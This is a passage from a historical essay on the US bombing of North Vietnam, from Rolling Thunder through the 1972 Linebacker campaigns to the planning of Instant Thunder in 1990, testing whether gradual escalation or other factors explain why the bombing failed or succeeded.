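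The next strike came twelve days later. In the meantime Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent Washington two irritated cables. He accepted gradual pressure but thought Washington was applying it badly. He complained that the long gaps, light attacks and fuss over diplomatic feelers were weakening the signal to the North, and he asked for several weeks of strikes that would move relentlessly towards Hanoi. When another strike was delayed, he added that almost any target would do, provided the attacks kept up their momentum.

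Johnson partly agreed, and from 19 March the strikes followed a weekly programme. But he and McNamara would not approve more than a week at a time, and they still chose individual targets themselves. At the end of March the Joint Chiefs submitted a twelve-week plan for cutting the North's roads, railways and bridges. They could recommend only the early weeks, because they had not agreed on the rest.

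### The April plateau and the May pause

At a policy review on 1 and 2 April, Johnson allowed American troops in the South to take the offensive but continued to increase the bombing only slowly. John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, objected that the decision on ground troops was right only if the air strikes were heavy enough "really to hurt the North Vietnamese". He repeated the warning in his last memorandum before leaving office at the end of the month. His successor, William Raborn, agreed that the bombing had not yet hurt the North.

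McCone had identified a real problem, since American soldiers would now suffer if the pressure on Hanoi proved too weak. But he offered no proof that heavier bombing would work, and his own agency had been sceptical of that too.

On 20 April McNamara met Taylor and the military commanders in Honolulu. They agreed to hold the bombing at about its existing level, put more effort into the war in the South, and not "kill the hostage" by destroying the valuable targets around Hanoi. Taylor went along with this, although six weeks earlier he had wanted a relentless advance. The bombing still increased slowly. The daily limit on armed reconnaissance flights, which looked for targets along the roads, rose from 24 in April to 40 in May and June. By then some of the barracks and depots within the permitted area were empty, and the Joint Chiefs complained that the increase had come too late to achieve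 surprise.

Johnson suspended the bombing on 13 May. He didn't expect Hanoi to respond, but he wanted to clear a path "either toward restoration of peace or toward increased military action". The North Vietnamese ambassador in Moscow refused to receive the American message explaining the pause, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry refused to pass it on. The American ambassador suggested softening the message before the British consul delivered it in Hanoi, but Washington refused. The bombing resumed on 18 May. A few hours later a North Vietnamese representative in Paris seemed to soften his government's terms, though later enquiries never established whether he had meant to.

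### A campaign that departed from its theory

Rolling Thunder was supposed to intensify steadily, but twelve days passed between its first two strikes. The bombing became regular in late March and was meant to level off a month later. The working group had liked Option C because officials could change its pace or stop it at will. That freedom was useful in Washington, but Schelling thought a threat was weaker when the coercer could call it off.

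The stated purpose also kept changing. The administration described the raids as reprisals in early February and as a response to aggression in general by the middle of the month. Taylor wanted them to break Hanoi's will. In late April the administration announced that their main purpose was interdiction, or stopping men and supplies from reaching the South. An observer in Hanoi could reasonably have wondered whether the bombing would end when Viet Cong attacks declined, when infiltration stopped, or only when the war was over.

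Hanoi would also have had to give up almost everything it was fighting for to end the bombing by complying. Taylor's terms in February required the North to cease its intervention and the Viet Cong to end their insurgency. In April Johnson offered talks without preconditions and a billion-dollar development programme for the region, but he did not change his aims for the talks. *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins* describes the American terms as "tantamount to a demand for their surrender". The communists already controlled more than half of South Vietnam and could see the Saigon government crumbling.

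Defenders of gradualism can fairly say that Washington never properly tried the theory. But Hanoi would have found Washington's terms just as hard to accept if the campaign had opened with heavy bombing.

### Schelling and McNaughton

Writers often trace Rolling Thunder to Schelling through McNaughton, whom Schelling advised. Echevarria writes that Schelling's advice covered the war's strategic direction, and the 1965 bombing in particular, but that the full extent of his involvement "remains unclear". Schelling later denied that his theories had directly influenced American policy in the Cold War. The journalist Fred Kaplan described the link in *Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), but Schelling's biographer, Robert Dodge, vigorously disputes his account.

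McNaughton helped write Option C and argued for a slower pace during the drafting. The planners' talk of hostages and of harm still to come also sounds like Schelling. But William Bundy, Rostow and at times even Mustin reasoned similarly, so the resemblance doesn't show where the planners got their ideas.

McNaughton also had doubts about the bombing. In January 1965 he was more skeptical of air strikes than McNamara was, and on 24 March, three weeks after the first strike, he concluded that the situation in the South probably could not improve without extreme measures against the North, American ground troops, or both.

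## Rolling Thunder, 1965–68: why it failed

Rolling Thunder lasted three years and eight months, longer than any earlier American air campaign. It began with about one raid a week on minor targets near the border, and by 1967 American aircraft were attacking almost every significant military and economic target in North Vietnam. Hanoi neither accepted American terms nor stopped sending men and supplies to the South.

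Critics of gradualism treat Rolling Thunder as their best case. They are right that the North Vietnamese made good use of the time the slow pace gave them. It is much less clear that a faster campaign would have succeeded.

### The scale of the campaign

The totals for the first three years come from *The Air War in North Vietnam*, another volume of the Pentagon Papers, and the CIA's *An Assessment of the Rolling Thunder Program Through December 1967*, finished in March 1968. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft.

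| Year | Sorties | Tons of bombs | US aircraft lost | Main areas and targets opened to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 55,000 | 33,000 | 171 | At first only the far south of the country, then areas further north and west |
| 1966 | 148,000 | 128,000 | 318 | Most of the north-east; oil stores at Hanoi and Haiphong |
| 1967 | 191,000 | about 240,000 | 366 | The main steelworks, Haiphong's power stations, fighter bases, Hanoi's chief bridge, the strip along the Chinese border |

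The tonnage for 1967 is an estimate, based on the CIA's statement that it was 50 percent more than in 1965 and 1966 combined. The sorties include support flights. Only 25,880 of the 1965 sorties were attacks, according to an earlier CIA memorandum, *Rolling Thunder* (1967).

Large areas stayed closed to bombing for much of the campaign. *The Rules of Defeat* (Drake, 1992), a thesis on the rules American pilots had to follow, describes a restricted circle reaching 30 miles from the centre of Hanoi. Every attack within ten miles of the centre needed special approval from the White House. Haiphong had smaller circles. Johnson relaxed these limits target by target until 31 March 1968, when he stopped the bombing north of the 19th parallel. He ended the rest of the campaign on 1 November.

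By the end of 1967 the bombing had put most of North Vietnam's modern industry out of action and cut its electricity generating capacity to about 35 per cent of the pre-war level. The CIA put the damage at nearly $420 million and the casualties at fewer than 76,000, or about 0.4 per cent of the population. In 1966 the United States spent $9.60 for every dollar of damage it did. The planners of 1964 had wanted to spare the North's factories so that they could keep threatening to destroy them, but Hanoi did not give in before or after the factories were wrecked.

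### How North Vietnam adapted

North Vietnam's air defences were weak in early 1965. By 1968 the country had 5,795 anti-aircraft guns at 1,158 sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* (2005). It also had Soviet missiles and fighters. After American reconnaissance found the first missile site in April 1965, McNaughton argued that leaving the sites alone would "be a signal to North Vietnam not to use them". That July, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American fighter.

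The missiles did most of their harm indirectly, by making pilots fly lower, where guns could reach them. The North fired almost 5,000 missiles and brought down 101 aircraft with them, while anti-aircraft fire caused about 68 per cent of all losses. The North Vietnamese also placed missile launchers inside the protected circle around Hanoi, where they could hit aircraft up to 27 miles from the city.

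The growth of these defences is strong evidence for the adaptation argument, though the initial fall in American loss rates complicates it. The CIA counted 6.7 aircraft lost per 1,000 attack sorties in 1965, 3.5 in 1966 and 3.0 in the first eight months of 1967. The Americans were adapting too, with radar jammers and special aircraft that hunted the missile sites. The rate began to climb again during 1967, when large numbers of bombers went to Hanoi and Haiphong. Loss rates against the heavily defended targets there, which Washington had left until last, were as much as nine times the average.

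North Vietnam assigned roughly 300,000 more people to its roads and railways during 1965 and early 1966. They could repair a cut road or a damaged bridge within hours, and trucks began travelling at night. Pentagon officials noticed in late 1966 that additional bombing achieved little, because more daytime patrols could not stop trucks that already moved only at night.

When the bombers cut the main bridges at Hanoi and Haiphong in 1967, the North Vietnamese built pontoon bridges and ferries that could carry more traffic than the originals. The CIA found that by the end of the year the country had more freight cars than before the bombing and could move more supplies than at any time since the attacks began. The bombing itself freed some of that capacity, because ruined factories no longer needed coal.

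The Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe gave North Vietnam $425 million in economic aid and $725 million in military aid in 1965 and 1966, while American bombs did about $200 million of damage. The North therefore received nearly six dollars in aid for each dollar of damage. These figures are rough estimates, and aid could not replace the labour spent on repairs.

Only some of these adaptations depended on the campaign being slow. A heavy initial attack could have hit the air defences before they grew, but the North could still have used its large reserve of labour for repairs, and the attack would probably have brought foreign aid at least as quickly.

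### The strikes on oil storage

North Vietnam had no oil fields or refineries, so it imported all its fuel, mostly from the Soviet Union through Haiphong, and kept much of it in large tank farms. In March 1966 the Joint Chiefs called an attack on this system the "highest priority action not yet approved". Walt Rostow, by then Johnson's national security adviser, supported the attacks, citing the bombing of Germany in the Second World War. Once the central stores began to run dry, he wrote, a country found it surprisingly hard to move the remaining fuel to the uses that mattered most. He insisted that the attacks be "systematic and sustained". The CIA, less hopeful, estimated in June that Hanoi could keep supporting the war without its bulk storage.

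McNamara had recommended most of the strikes by the end of March, but Johnson waited three months. South Vietnam was in another political crisis, and several governments were trying to arrange peace talks. The order went out after a Canadian envoy, Chester Ronning, returned from Hanoi in June with nothing to report. Bad weather delayed the raid. Then a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal* learned of the plan, details appeared on a newswire, and the Pentagon either cancelled the attack or pretended to cancel it.

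The aircraft finally struck on 29 June. They seemed to have destroyed the Hanoi tank farm and about 80 per cent of the one at Haiphong, with the loss of one aircraft. A senior Air Force commander in Saigon called it the most important strike of the war. Washington then made destroying the whole fuel system the first priority and lifted the limit on sorties against it.

By the end of July, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the Americans had destroyed 70 per cent of the capacity at the large storage sites, but only 7 per cent at known dispersed sites. Total capacity had fallen from about 185,000 tons to about 75,000, which was still far more than the country needed.

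The North Vietnamese had started preparing in the summer of 1965, a year before the raid. They imported extra fuel, built small underground tanks at scattered sites and left drums along the roads. They had good reason to expect an attack. American jets had destroyed almost a quarter of their oil in August 1964, as the historian Mark Clodfelter records in *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2024), and the American press had discussed further strikes. After the raid, tankers anchored off Haiphong and unloaded into barges, usually at night.

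The North also kept dispersing its storage during the attacks, while American pilots were searching for the dispersed sites. At the end of July, small sites had about a third of the remaining 75,000 tons of capacity. By the end of the year, the large sites held about 26,000 tons, and the medium and small ones held between 58,000 and 68,000. If the two estimates are comparable, dispersed storage more than doubled in five months.

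In September Admiral Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, shifted the bombers to other targets. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency reported that month that they had found no sign of a fuel shortage. McNamara told senators in January 1967 that imports were probably as high as if the Americans had never hit the Haiphong docks. Ho Chi Minh had used the strikes to get more aid from China and the Soviet Union.

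If the Americans had attacked the North's oil storage in the spring of 1965, much less of the fuel would have been in drums and small tanks, so the delay clearly helped the North. But tankers could have unloaded offshore in 1965 too, unless the Americans had mined the approaches. The communist forces in the South used none of the North's fuel, and trucks on the supply routes through Laos used less than 5 per cent of it, so Hanoi could have lost most of its oil and still kept those trucks running.

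### The Jason study

The 5 per cent estimate came from a group of scientists who spent the summer of 1966 studying the war for McNamara. They worked through Jason, a division of the Institute for Defense Analyses that recruited outside scholars for government studies. The group grew to 67 people, 20 of them from the institute's staff. It heard ten days of briefings from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies in June, and delivered four reports at the end of August.

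The scientists concluded that the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war at its current level. North Vietnam was mainly a subsistence farming country that produced few weapons. It passed along Soviet and Chinese supplies, in amounts so small that a small part of the transport network could carry them. The scientists accepted that political restrictions had made the bombing less effective, but didn't think this could explain the result. They expected little more from a larger campaign, even one that mined the harbours.

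The scientists also criticised the planners for largely ignoring the finding by historians and social scientists that a direct attack on a society tends to increase support for its government and make people more determined to resist. The planners had also measured damage in the North without asking how it affected the war in the South. The scientists found no basis for judging whether any feasible amount of bombing would work, which is a more cautious claim than saying that none would.

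The study was less independent than its reputation suggests. The scientists relied on the government's own intelligence, and McNamara, who was already losing faith in the bombing, had asked them to examine the alternative they recommended, a barrier of mines and sensors across the infiltration routes. But events in 1967 tested their forecast fairly. Johnson allowed much heavier attacks on many new targets, and by the end of the year the flow of supplies to the South had reached record levels. The test was incomplete because the port of Haiphong was still open.

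### How Hanoi interpreted the small steps

If the signalling argument is right, the light raids of early 1965 should have convinced Hanoi that Washington would never go much further. Direct evidence of what Hanoi's leaders thought is scarce, and *Rolling Thunder 1965* (Drew 1986), a paper for the US Air Force's Air University, warns that the histories and interviews Hanoi has released may not be objective. In a letter from February 1965, published after the war, Le Duan, the head of the Communist Party, wrote that he hoped to win before the United States could commit a large army. He may have doubted American resolve, or he may equally have feared it and wanted to hurry.

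The North's preparations are better evidence. Its government stored fuel in preparation for attacks that came a year later, moved people out of the cities and built up its air defences. It would hardly have done all this if it had expected the bombing to stay light. Critics of gradualism usually make the signalling and adaptation arguments together, but in this case the two conflict, because the more thoroughly the North prepared for heavier bombing, the less likely it is that the light raids had reassured it.

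American officials reached a similar view. In January 1966 McNamara told Johnson that the communists took the previous year's reinforcements as a sign that the United States was determined to avoid defeat, and that they expected more troops to follow. They fought on because they believed they could outlast the Americans. A year later the CIA reported that Hanoi's leaders were saying, in private as well as in public, that they would endure even heavier bombing rather than accept a settlement on less than their own terms.

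### An illustrative calculation

The more often resolute coercers start small, the less a small first step should lower the target's estimate of the coercer's resolve. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can illustrate this with invented numbers.

Suppose the target thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the coercer is resolute. An irresolute coercer opens small 90 per cent of the time, and a resolute one does so only 20 per cent of the time. Then, after a small opening:

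P(resolute) = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18

Of 100 such coercers, 10 resolute ones and 45 irresolute ones would open small. A small opening therefore lowers the target's estimate that the coercer is resolute from 50 per cent to 18 per cent, so the critics are right to worry.

If a resolute coercer instead opens small 60 per cent of the time because it fears a wider war, then 30 resolute and 45 irresolute coercers out of the same 100 would open small. The estimated chance that a coercer who opens small is resolute then falls only to 40 per cent. Johnson's case was probably closer to this one. Hanoi knew that China backed it, so it could see why even a determined American government might begin cautiously.

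The target also keeps learning after the first step. Suppose a resolute coercer is four times as likely as an irresolute one to send a large army. When the army arrives, the target's estimate of the chance that the coercer is resolute rises from 18 to 47 per cent, or from 40 to 73 per cent if it started higher. In early 1966 the United States was planning to increase its forces in Vietnam from 220,000 to more than 400,000. Any impression of weakness left by the first raids is unlikely to have survived that increase.

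### The case for a faster campaign

Air Force leaders had wanted to open with 16 to 28 days of concentrated attacks on transport, bridges, power stations and industry, and Sharp supported the idea. In January 1967 he complained that only 1 per cent of some 81,000 sorties had gone against targets on the Joint Chiefs' list, and that Haiphong was still open. He believed the bombing could still succeed if Washington lifted its restrictions. That August the Senate's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee agreed with him. In *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967), it blamed "the doctrine of 'gradualism'" and excessive controls for having "shackled the true potential of airpower". Sharp later wrote that the United States could have won by continuing the campaign and easing the restrictions in 1968.

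Sharp's argument is strongest on the losses among American aircrews. Drake concludes that the rules of engagement made the campaign terribly inefficient and guaranteed the loss of many men and aircraft. But Drake doubts that the rules alone caused the failure, and says the available evidence cannot settle whether the United States would have won without them.

The supply figures are strong evidence against Sharp's argument. According to *The Air Wars in Vietnam*, communist battalions in the South fought on average one day in thirty, and the communist forces there needed a total of only 34 tons of supplies a day from outside the South, or seven truckloads. North Vietnam was importing 5,700 tons a day and had the capacity to import 17,200. In February 1967 Defense Department analysts estimated that unrestricted bombing, together with mining the harbours, would reduce that capacity to 7,200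 tons. That was still more than the North was importing, and more than 200 times what the forces in the South needed from outside.

As early as August 1965, the Joint Chiefs remarked that the amount of supplies the North Vietnamese sent south was "primarily a function of their own choosing". In March 1965, Sharp had expected even limited bombing to make support for the Viet Cong too burdensome.

The United States never tried opening with a heavy attack, so the effect on the will of Hanoi's leaders remains uncertain. A three-week attack might have shocked them in a way the slow campaign did not. But they were close to winning in the South, and the United States was demanding that they give up. Drew also doubts that an intensive campaign would have changed the result. Air Force doctrine assumed a modern industrial enemy and called for destroying its capacity to fight. North Vietnam was not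 industrial, and Washington only wanted to persuade it to stop fighting.

### Pape's explanation

In Robert Pape's account, the pace of the bombing hardly matters. *Hammer and Anvil* (2022) restates his theory, which he based on 40 strategic air campaigns between the First World War and 1991. In this theory, governments in a serious dispute want above all to win, so hurting their civilians or attacking their leaders seldom makes them concede. They concede when they come to believe that their military strategy for taking or holding the disputed territory cannot succeed.

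Air power does this best alongside an army. Aircraft can destroy enemy troops who mass to stop the army, and the army can defeat them piece by piece if they scatter to escape the aircraft. Pape calls this combination "hammer and anvil". He warns that even when it works, it is seldom much quicker or less costly than outright victory.

Guerrillas rarely gather in large numbers and need few supplies, so there was little that Rolling Thunder could deny them. Pape thinks the bombing of 1972 worked better because the North had launched a conventional invasion by then.

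The theory fits the 34 tons a day very well, but it slightly oversimplifies the war in the South. North Vietnamese regulars fought large battles there from late 1965, and the North increased its infiltration from three battalions a month to a dozen within about a year. The CIA thought the bombing lowered the size of the force that the North could support, though the limit stayed well above what Hanoi was using. The communists were protected by their ability to choose when to fight. As McNaughton observed, they could refuse battle if supplies ran short.

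### Conflicting aims and confused signals

Clodfelter's *The Limits of Air Power* (1989) puts more of the blame on Johnson's aims. Johnson wanted an independent, non-communist South Vietnam, which Clodfelter calls a positive aim, and this required force. But he also had negative aims that required restraint, since he wanted to avoid a wider war, protect his social programmes and not look like a bully to poorer countries. Gradual bombing was the compromise. This explains well why the campaign was slow, but it does not mean that Johnson would have won without restraint. Clodfelter also thinks the guerrilla war made bombing the North's supply lines and industry largely useless.

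The administration's two military purposes also conflicted. In January 1966 McNaughton wrote that persuading Hanoi called for painful strikes with long gaps between them, so that its leaders would fear the next one and could negotiate without losing face. Cutting supply lines called for heavy, continuous bombing, so no programme could do both well. For the moment he favoured cutting supply lines, because Hanoi was unlikely to talk soon. Washington therefore attacked transport steadily while still hoping the attacks would work as a carefully timed threat.

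The political scientist Wallace Thies argued in *When Governments Collide* (1980) that neither Washington nor Hanoi could send or receive signals as precisely as gradual escalation required. Departments in Washington wanted different things from the bombing, and military routines often decided what happened on a given day. Hanoi's leaders had their own disputes and commitments, which made it hard for them to change course in response to signals.

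In late November 1966 Hanoi seemed to offer talks through Poland. On 4 December, and again on the 13th and 14th, American aircraft attacked a rail yard near Hanoi under an authorisation unrelated to the talks. Hanoi accused the Americans of killing civilians, and the talks never took place. The raids were very badly timed, although it is unknown whether the talks would have led anywhere.

Clearer signals would have helped only if Hanoi could have accepted the terms they conveyed. Alexander George raised the same objection. Most of his conditions for success were missing or weak, above all the target's belief that the coercer cared more about the outcome. The evidence fits George and Pape best. Hanoi cared more about the South than Washington did, and bombing the North did little to stop Hanoi from fighting in the South. The slow pace made the campaign more expensive and sometimes ridiculous,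 but was probably not the main reason it failed.

### China's part in the war

In January 1966 George Ball warned Johnson that sustained bombing would "more than likely" lead to war with China, probably within six to nine months. He thought the danger lay in gradual escalation, because each failure would create pressure for another step, until the United States hit something China could not ignore.

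China was already in the war, though not openly. According to the historian Chen Jian, it sent about 320,000 support troops to North Vietnam between 1965 and 1969, peaking at about 170,000 in 1967. They repaired railways, built roads and defences, and manned anti-aircraft guns that fired on American aircraft. Their presence freed North Vietnamese soldiers to go south. But China sent no infantry to fight the Americans in the south, and both Beijing and Washington said little publicly about their clashes.

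In the spring of 1965 Beijing also sent Washington messages through other governments, saying that it would not start a war with the United States but would fight if the Americans attacked China. American officials generally agreed that China would also send combat forces to save the Hanoi government from destruction. They were less sure what China would do if the communists were merely losing in the South.

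Restraint on the ground deserves much of the credit for keeping China out. The United States did not invade the North, and Johnson repeatedly said that he did not want to destroy its government. The case for crediting the limits on bombing is weaker. In December 1965 the CIA correctly predicted that China would not enter the war over strikes on North Vietnam's oil. In 1967 American aircraft bombed Hanoi, Haiphong and railways close to the Chinese border, and China still did not fight openly. Some of the 1965 limits were probably tighter than necessary.

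The risk of Chinese intervention is easier to judge in hindsight. By 1967 China had seen the United States bomb North Vietnam for two years without invading it. In February 1965 Beijing had no such record to go by, and a sudden attack on the airfields around Hanoi might have looked like preparation for an invasion.

### The four questions

Hanoi may have thought the United States hesitant after the first raids, but not for long. It expected the Americans to send more troops and drop more bombs, and it expected to outlast them. In February 1967 Ho Chi Minh rejected Johnson's conditions for talks and insisted that the bombing stop first, although the bombing was by then far heavier than in 1965.

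North Vietnam adapted on a very large scale, and pauses in the bombing also helped it. American commanders reported heavy movements of supplies during the New Year truce at the end of 1966, and again during the truce in February 1967, when Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to start talks.

With heavier bombing at the start, the United States would probably have destroyed more oil and lost fewer aircraft over Hanoi. It would probably still not have won the war, because the communist forces in the South needed too few supplies from the North. Huggins blames the failure on Cold War circumstances and American mistakes.

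Restraint probably helped prevent a wider war, mainly because the United States never invaded the North. The gradual pace of the bombing may also have helped, but China tolerated the much heavier attacks of 1967, which suggests that Johnson could have escalated faster without drawing China into the war.

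## The heavier air campaigns of 1972 and 1991

Critics of gradual bombing most often contrast Rolling Thunder with two heavier campaigns. In December 1972 President Nixon sent heavy bombers over Hanoi, and North Vietnam signed a peace agreement the next month. In January 1991 an American-led coalition opened its war against Iraq with the heaviest air attack it could manage, and six weeks later Iraq had lost Kuwait. Both campaigns achieved something, but in each case the government being bombed was fighting the kind of war that aircraft can do most to stop, and it could survive giving in to the main demand.

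### The Easter Offensive and Linebacker I

On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with 120,000 regular troops and hundreds of tanks and heavy guns. Le Duan had set the plan in motion the previous June. According to HistoryNet's *How Nixon's Operation Linebacker Countered North Vietnam's All-Out Bid*, he calculated that Hanoi had the political will to keep fighting and America did not. The United States had only about 6,000 combat troops left in the South. By early May the invaders had taken the provincial capital of Quang Tri and were threatening two more, Kontum and An Loc, which is 60 miles from Saigon.

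Nixon at first responded to the offensive gradually. In Operation Freedom Train, American aircraft bombed up to 60 miles into North Vietnam in the first week of April, then as far as the 18th parallel, then the 20th. Nixon also moved more than a hundred extra B-52 heavy bombers into the region and sent twenty of them against oil stores at Haiphong as a warning. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wanted to give "an impression of implacable determination to prevail". On 2 May Kissinger met Le Duc Tho, Hanoi's negotiator, who told him that the offensive would continue.

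On 8 May Nixon announced that he would mine North Vietnam's ports and bomb its supply system. The new campaign, later called Linebacker I, opened in earnest on 10 May, when the Navy alone flew 176 attack sorties, according to the Military.com article *Operation Linebacker II* (2025). American aircraft attacked bridges, the railways from China, fuel depots, warehouses, power stations and air defences. They had dropped roughly 155,000 tons of bombs by 23 October, when Nixon stopped bombing the northern part of North Vietnam.

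Pape (1996) describes the effects in *Bombing to Win*. Overland imports fell from 160,000 tons a month to 30,000, and imports by sea fell from 250,000 tons to almost nothing. Shipments to the troops in the South dropped by three-quarters. North Vietnamese gunners fired about 8,000 shells a day at An Loc in April, but fewer than 300 a day by early June. The offensive stalled, and South Vietnamese troops recaptured Quang Tri. On 8 October, Tho dropped Hanoi's long-standing demand that a coalition replace South Vietnamese President Nguyen Van Thieu's government.

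The 1972 campaigns are the closest the Vietnam War comes to a fair comparison between gradual escalation and heavier force. Nixon used small steps in April, in Freedom Train, and failed, then used heavier force from May, in Linebacker I, and succeeded. But the campaigns differed in more than pace. Freedom Train was mostly meant to frighten Hanoi, while Linebacker I was meant to cut off its army's supplies. Hanoi was winning on the ground when Le Duc Tho turned Kissinger down in May, and losing when he compromised in October. Linebacker I also lasted five months, so it is hard to call it a quick blow.

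In *Breaker of Armies*, Haun and Jackson doubt that bombing the North did much to stop the offensive. They argue that air attacks on North Vietnamese troops on or near the battlefield did more. The dates give them some support. At the end of June, American intelligence thought the North Vietnamese army still had two months of supplies, but the shelling of An Loc had nearly stopped weeks earlier, so the mining of Haiphong can hardly have been the cause. Pape, who gives Linebacker I much more credit, also describes B-52 raids near Kontum that forced the attackers to keep their supplies far from the city. On either account, the bombing depended on South Vietnamese soldiers holding their ground, which they probably couldn't have done without air support.

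### The December bombing

The October agreement collapsed because Thieu, America's ally, opposed it. He objected that the draft left North Vietnamese troops in the South, asked for 69 changes and denounced it in a broadcast on 24 October. Nixon did not want to force him to sign two weeks before the presidential election, so he told Kissinger to cancel a planned trip to Hanoi. When talks with Tho resumed in November, Kissinger asked for changes to placate Thieu, and Tho stalled. HistoryNet explains that Le Duan expected Nixon to need an agreement, whatever its terms, before a new Congress met on 3 January. *The 11 Days of Xmas* adds that Congress would probably have cut off the money for the war. The talks broke down on 13 December. *Operation Linebacker II* says the North Vietnamese walked out, but Pape says Kissinger did.

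Linebacker II ran from 18 to 29 December. The U.S. Air Force's *1972*, an official history page, counts 700 night sorties by B-52s and 650 daytime strikes by smaller aircraft. The aircraft dropped about 20,000 tons of bombs on 59 targets, mostly in and around Hanoi and Haiphong. Air Force Global Strike Command puts this at 13 per cent of the tonnage dropped during the five months of Linebacker I, which is the basis for the estimate of 155,000 tons above. An Air Force survey estimated that the bombers did 55 per cent damage to the rail yards they hit, 29 per cent to the power stations and 9 per cent to the airfields.

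North Vietnam's gunners and missile crews shot down 26 aircraft, including 15 B-52s. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, those bombers carried 92 men, and rescuers reached only 26 of them before the North Vietnamese did. The Americans lost about one B-52 for every 47 sorties, or 2 per cent. Pape puts the usual limit an air force can sustain at 5 per cent on a single mission. He rejects the popular view that the campaign worked by terror. The North counted 1,318 dead in Hanoi and 305 in Haiphong, far fewer than in the city raids of the Second World War. B-52 navigators had orders not to release their bombs unless they were certain of the aiming point.

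Air Force Global Strike Command says the North had run out of anti-aircraft missiles by the end of the bombing. Hanoi agreed to resume serious talks, and the parties signed the Paris Peace Accords on 27 January 1973.

### October's terms and January's

The January text differed from the October draft in about a dozen places. Pape lists the most important changes, and they are small.

| Issue | October 1972 draft | January 1973 agreement |
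|---|---|---|
| North Vietnamese troops in the South | Stay | Stay |
| Thieu's government | Stays, with an election to follow | The same |
| National council to oversee the election | Described as an "administrative structure" | The phrase is gone |
| Zone between North and South | No wording that treats it as a military boundary | Wording that implies it is one |
| Signing | South Vietnam formally recognises the southern communists | A procedure that avoids this |
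| Inspection of the cease-fire | Weaker | Somewhat stronger |

Kissinger called the changes he was seeking "window-dressing". The Vietnam War Commemoration's *December 18, 1972* describes some scholars who find the two texts largely indistinguishable and point out that North Vietnam's negotiators had wanted to sign the first one.

The December bombing did gain something. Hanoi had been stalling, with good reason to think that time was on its side, and after the bombing it stopped stalling. The changes to the agreement also let Washington deny that it had forced the deal on its ally. Duff (2017), in *Coercion from the Air*, counts showing resolve to Saigon as one of the campaign's two purposes. But Hanoi mostly returned to terms it had already accepted, which is much easier than making new concessions.

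Sir Robert Thompson, a British expert on guerrilla war, thought Nixon stopped too early and that the North Vietnamese "would have taken any terms". Pape disagrees, because the bombing had weakened their ability to attack but had little effect on their ability to hold the land they already occupied. Nobody tested Thompson's claim, since Nixon never made withdrawal from the South a condition for stopping.

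The bombing may have had a lasting effect. By November 1973 American analysts thought the North was strong enough for another full-scale offensive, but it waited until 1975. The CIA's station chief in Saigon believed that fear of American aircraft was an important reason for the delay. Hanoi authorised the final offensives only after Nixon had resigned. If the station chief was right, the threat of more bombing deterred Hanoi for about two years because it again planned to win with a conventional army.

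### What else had changed since 1968

North Vietnam had needed few supplies to keep a guerrilla war going. In 1972 its conventional forces used several thousand tons of fuel and ammunition a day, compared with a few hundred in 1968, and their tanks were useless if they ran out of fuel during a battle. Hanoi had switched to conventional warfare partly because the guerrilla war was failing. The share of the South's population living in areas the communists controlled or contested fell from 23 per cent in 1968 to 3 per cent by the end of 1971.

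The United States was also asking for less. Johnson had wanted Hanoi to abandon the war in the South, while Nixon was willing to leave North Vietnamese troops there if he could bring home American troops and prisoners of war. According to *The Easter Offensive and the Second Air War*, unilateral American concessions had been bringing the two sides' positions closer together by August 1971. Pape argues that smaller demands cannot explain the result, because in May 1972 Hanoi refused a cease-fire that would have left it with more territory than it eventually got. That refusal is good evidence that the concessions weren't enough by themselves, but it doesn't show that Hanoi would have signed without them.

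China and the Soviet Union both wanted better relations with Washington, and some historians think they pushed Hanoi into the agreement. Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972 and Moscow in May, two weeks after mining a harbour that Soviet ships used. Pape finds that the two powers pressed Hanoi in late 1971 to negotiate, without success, but finds no evidence of direct pressure once the offensive had started. The Soviet Union kept up its aid through 1972, and China increased its own in June. A communist editor in Hanoi admitted that summer that the North had lost some political support from its allies, but said that "what counts is material support".

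The thaw probably mattered more for what it allowed Nixon to do. Johnson had worried for years that attacking Haiphong or the Chinese border might start a larger war. Nixon had much less reason to fear this, so it was less risky for him to mine the port and fight the campaign that critics wish Johnson had fought in 1965.

### How the lesson became doctrine

Airmen had their own reasons to conclude that the 1972 bombing would have worked if it had come sooner. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Gradualism on Trial* observes that the Air Force had always defined itself by its ability to strike far from the battlefield better than any other service, and that it did not get to use that ability fully over North Vietnam until the war was nearly over. Laslie's *Air Power's Lost Cause* (2021) treats the belief that the 1972 bombing "won" the war as a truism that hides a much more complicated record.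 Leonard's *Learning from History* (1994) had already examined the Air Force's view of Linebacker II as a success alongside its basic doctrine.

Caspar Weinberger gave the lesson its best-known political form in a speech in November 1984, a year after a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut. He proposed six tests for sending troops into combat. The United States should do so only for vital interests, and then wholeheartedly, with the clear intention of winning. It should have defined objectives, keep checking that its forces match them, and have reasonable assurance of support from the public and Congress. It should use force only as a last resort.

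Of Weinberger's tests, only the one requiring wholehearted commitment bears directly on gradualism. The others concern whether to fight at all, and Johnson's war in 1965 would have been hard to justify under several of them. Someone who applied the tests strictly might have advised Johnson to stay out of Vietnam rather than to bomb harder.

Colin Powell, who had served twice in Vietnam, was Weinberger's military assistant at the time. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 1989, he became known for insisting on overwhelming force. In a 1992 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he warned against experts who recommend a little surgical bombing and then, when it fails, a little escalation. His version of the doctrine favoured large armies as well as large air raids, which soon put him at odds with Air Force planners.

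### Instant Thunder

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Within days Colonel John Warden, a planner on the Air Staff in Washington, had a plan to force Iraq out, which he called Instant Thunder to distinguish it from Rolling Thunder. Aircraft would strike 84 targets in six days, including Saddam Hussein's headquarters, telephone exchanges, power stations, oil refineries and air defences. Warden left Iraq's ground troops off the list. He expected the attack to kill Saddam, bring him down, cut him off from his army, or make him leave Kuwait for fear of these outcomes. Pape calls this strategy decapitation.

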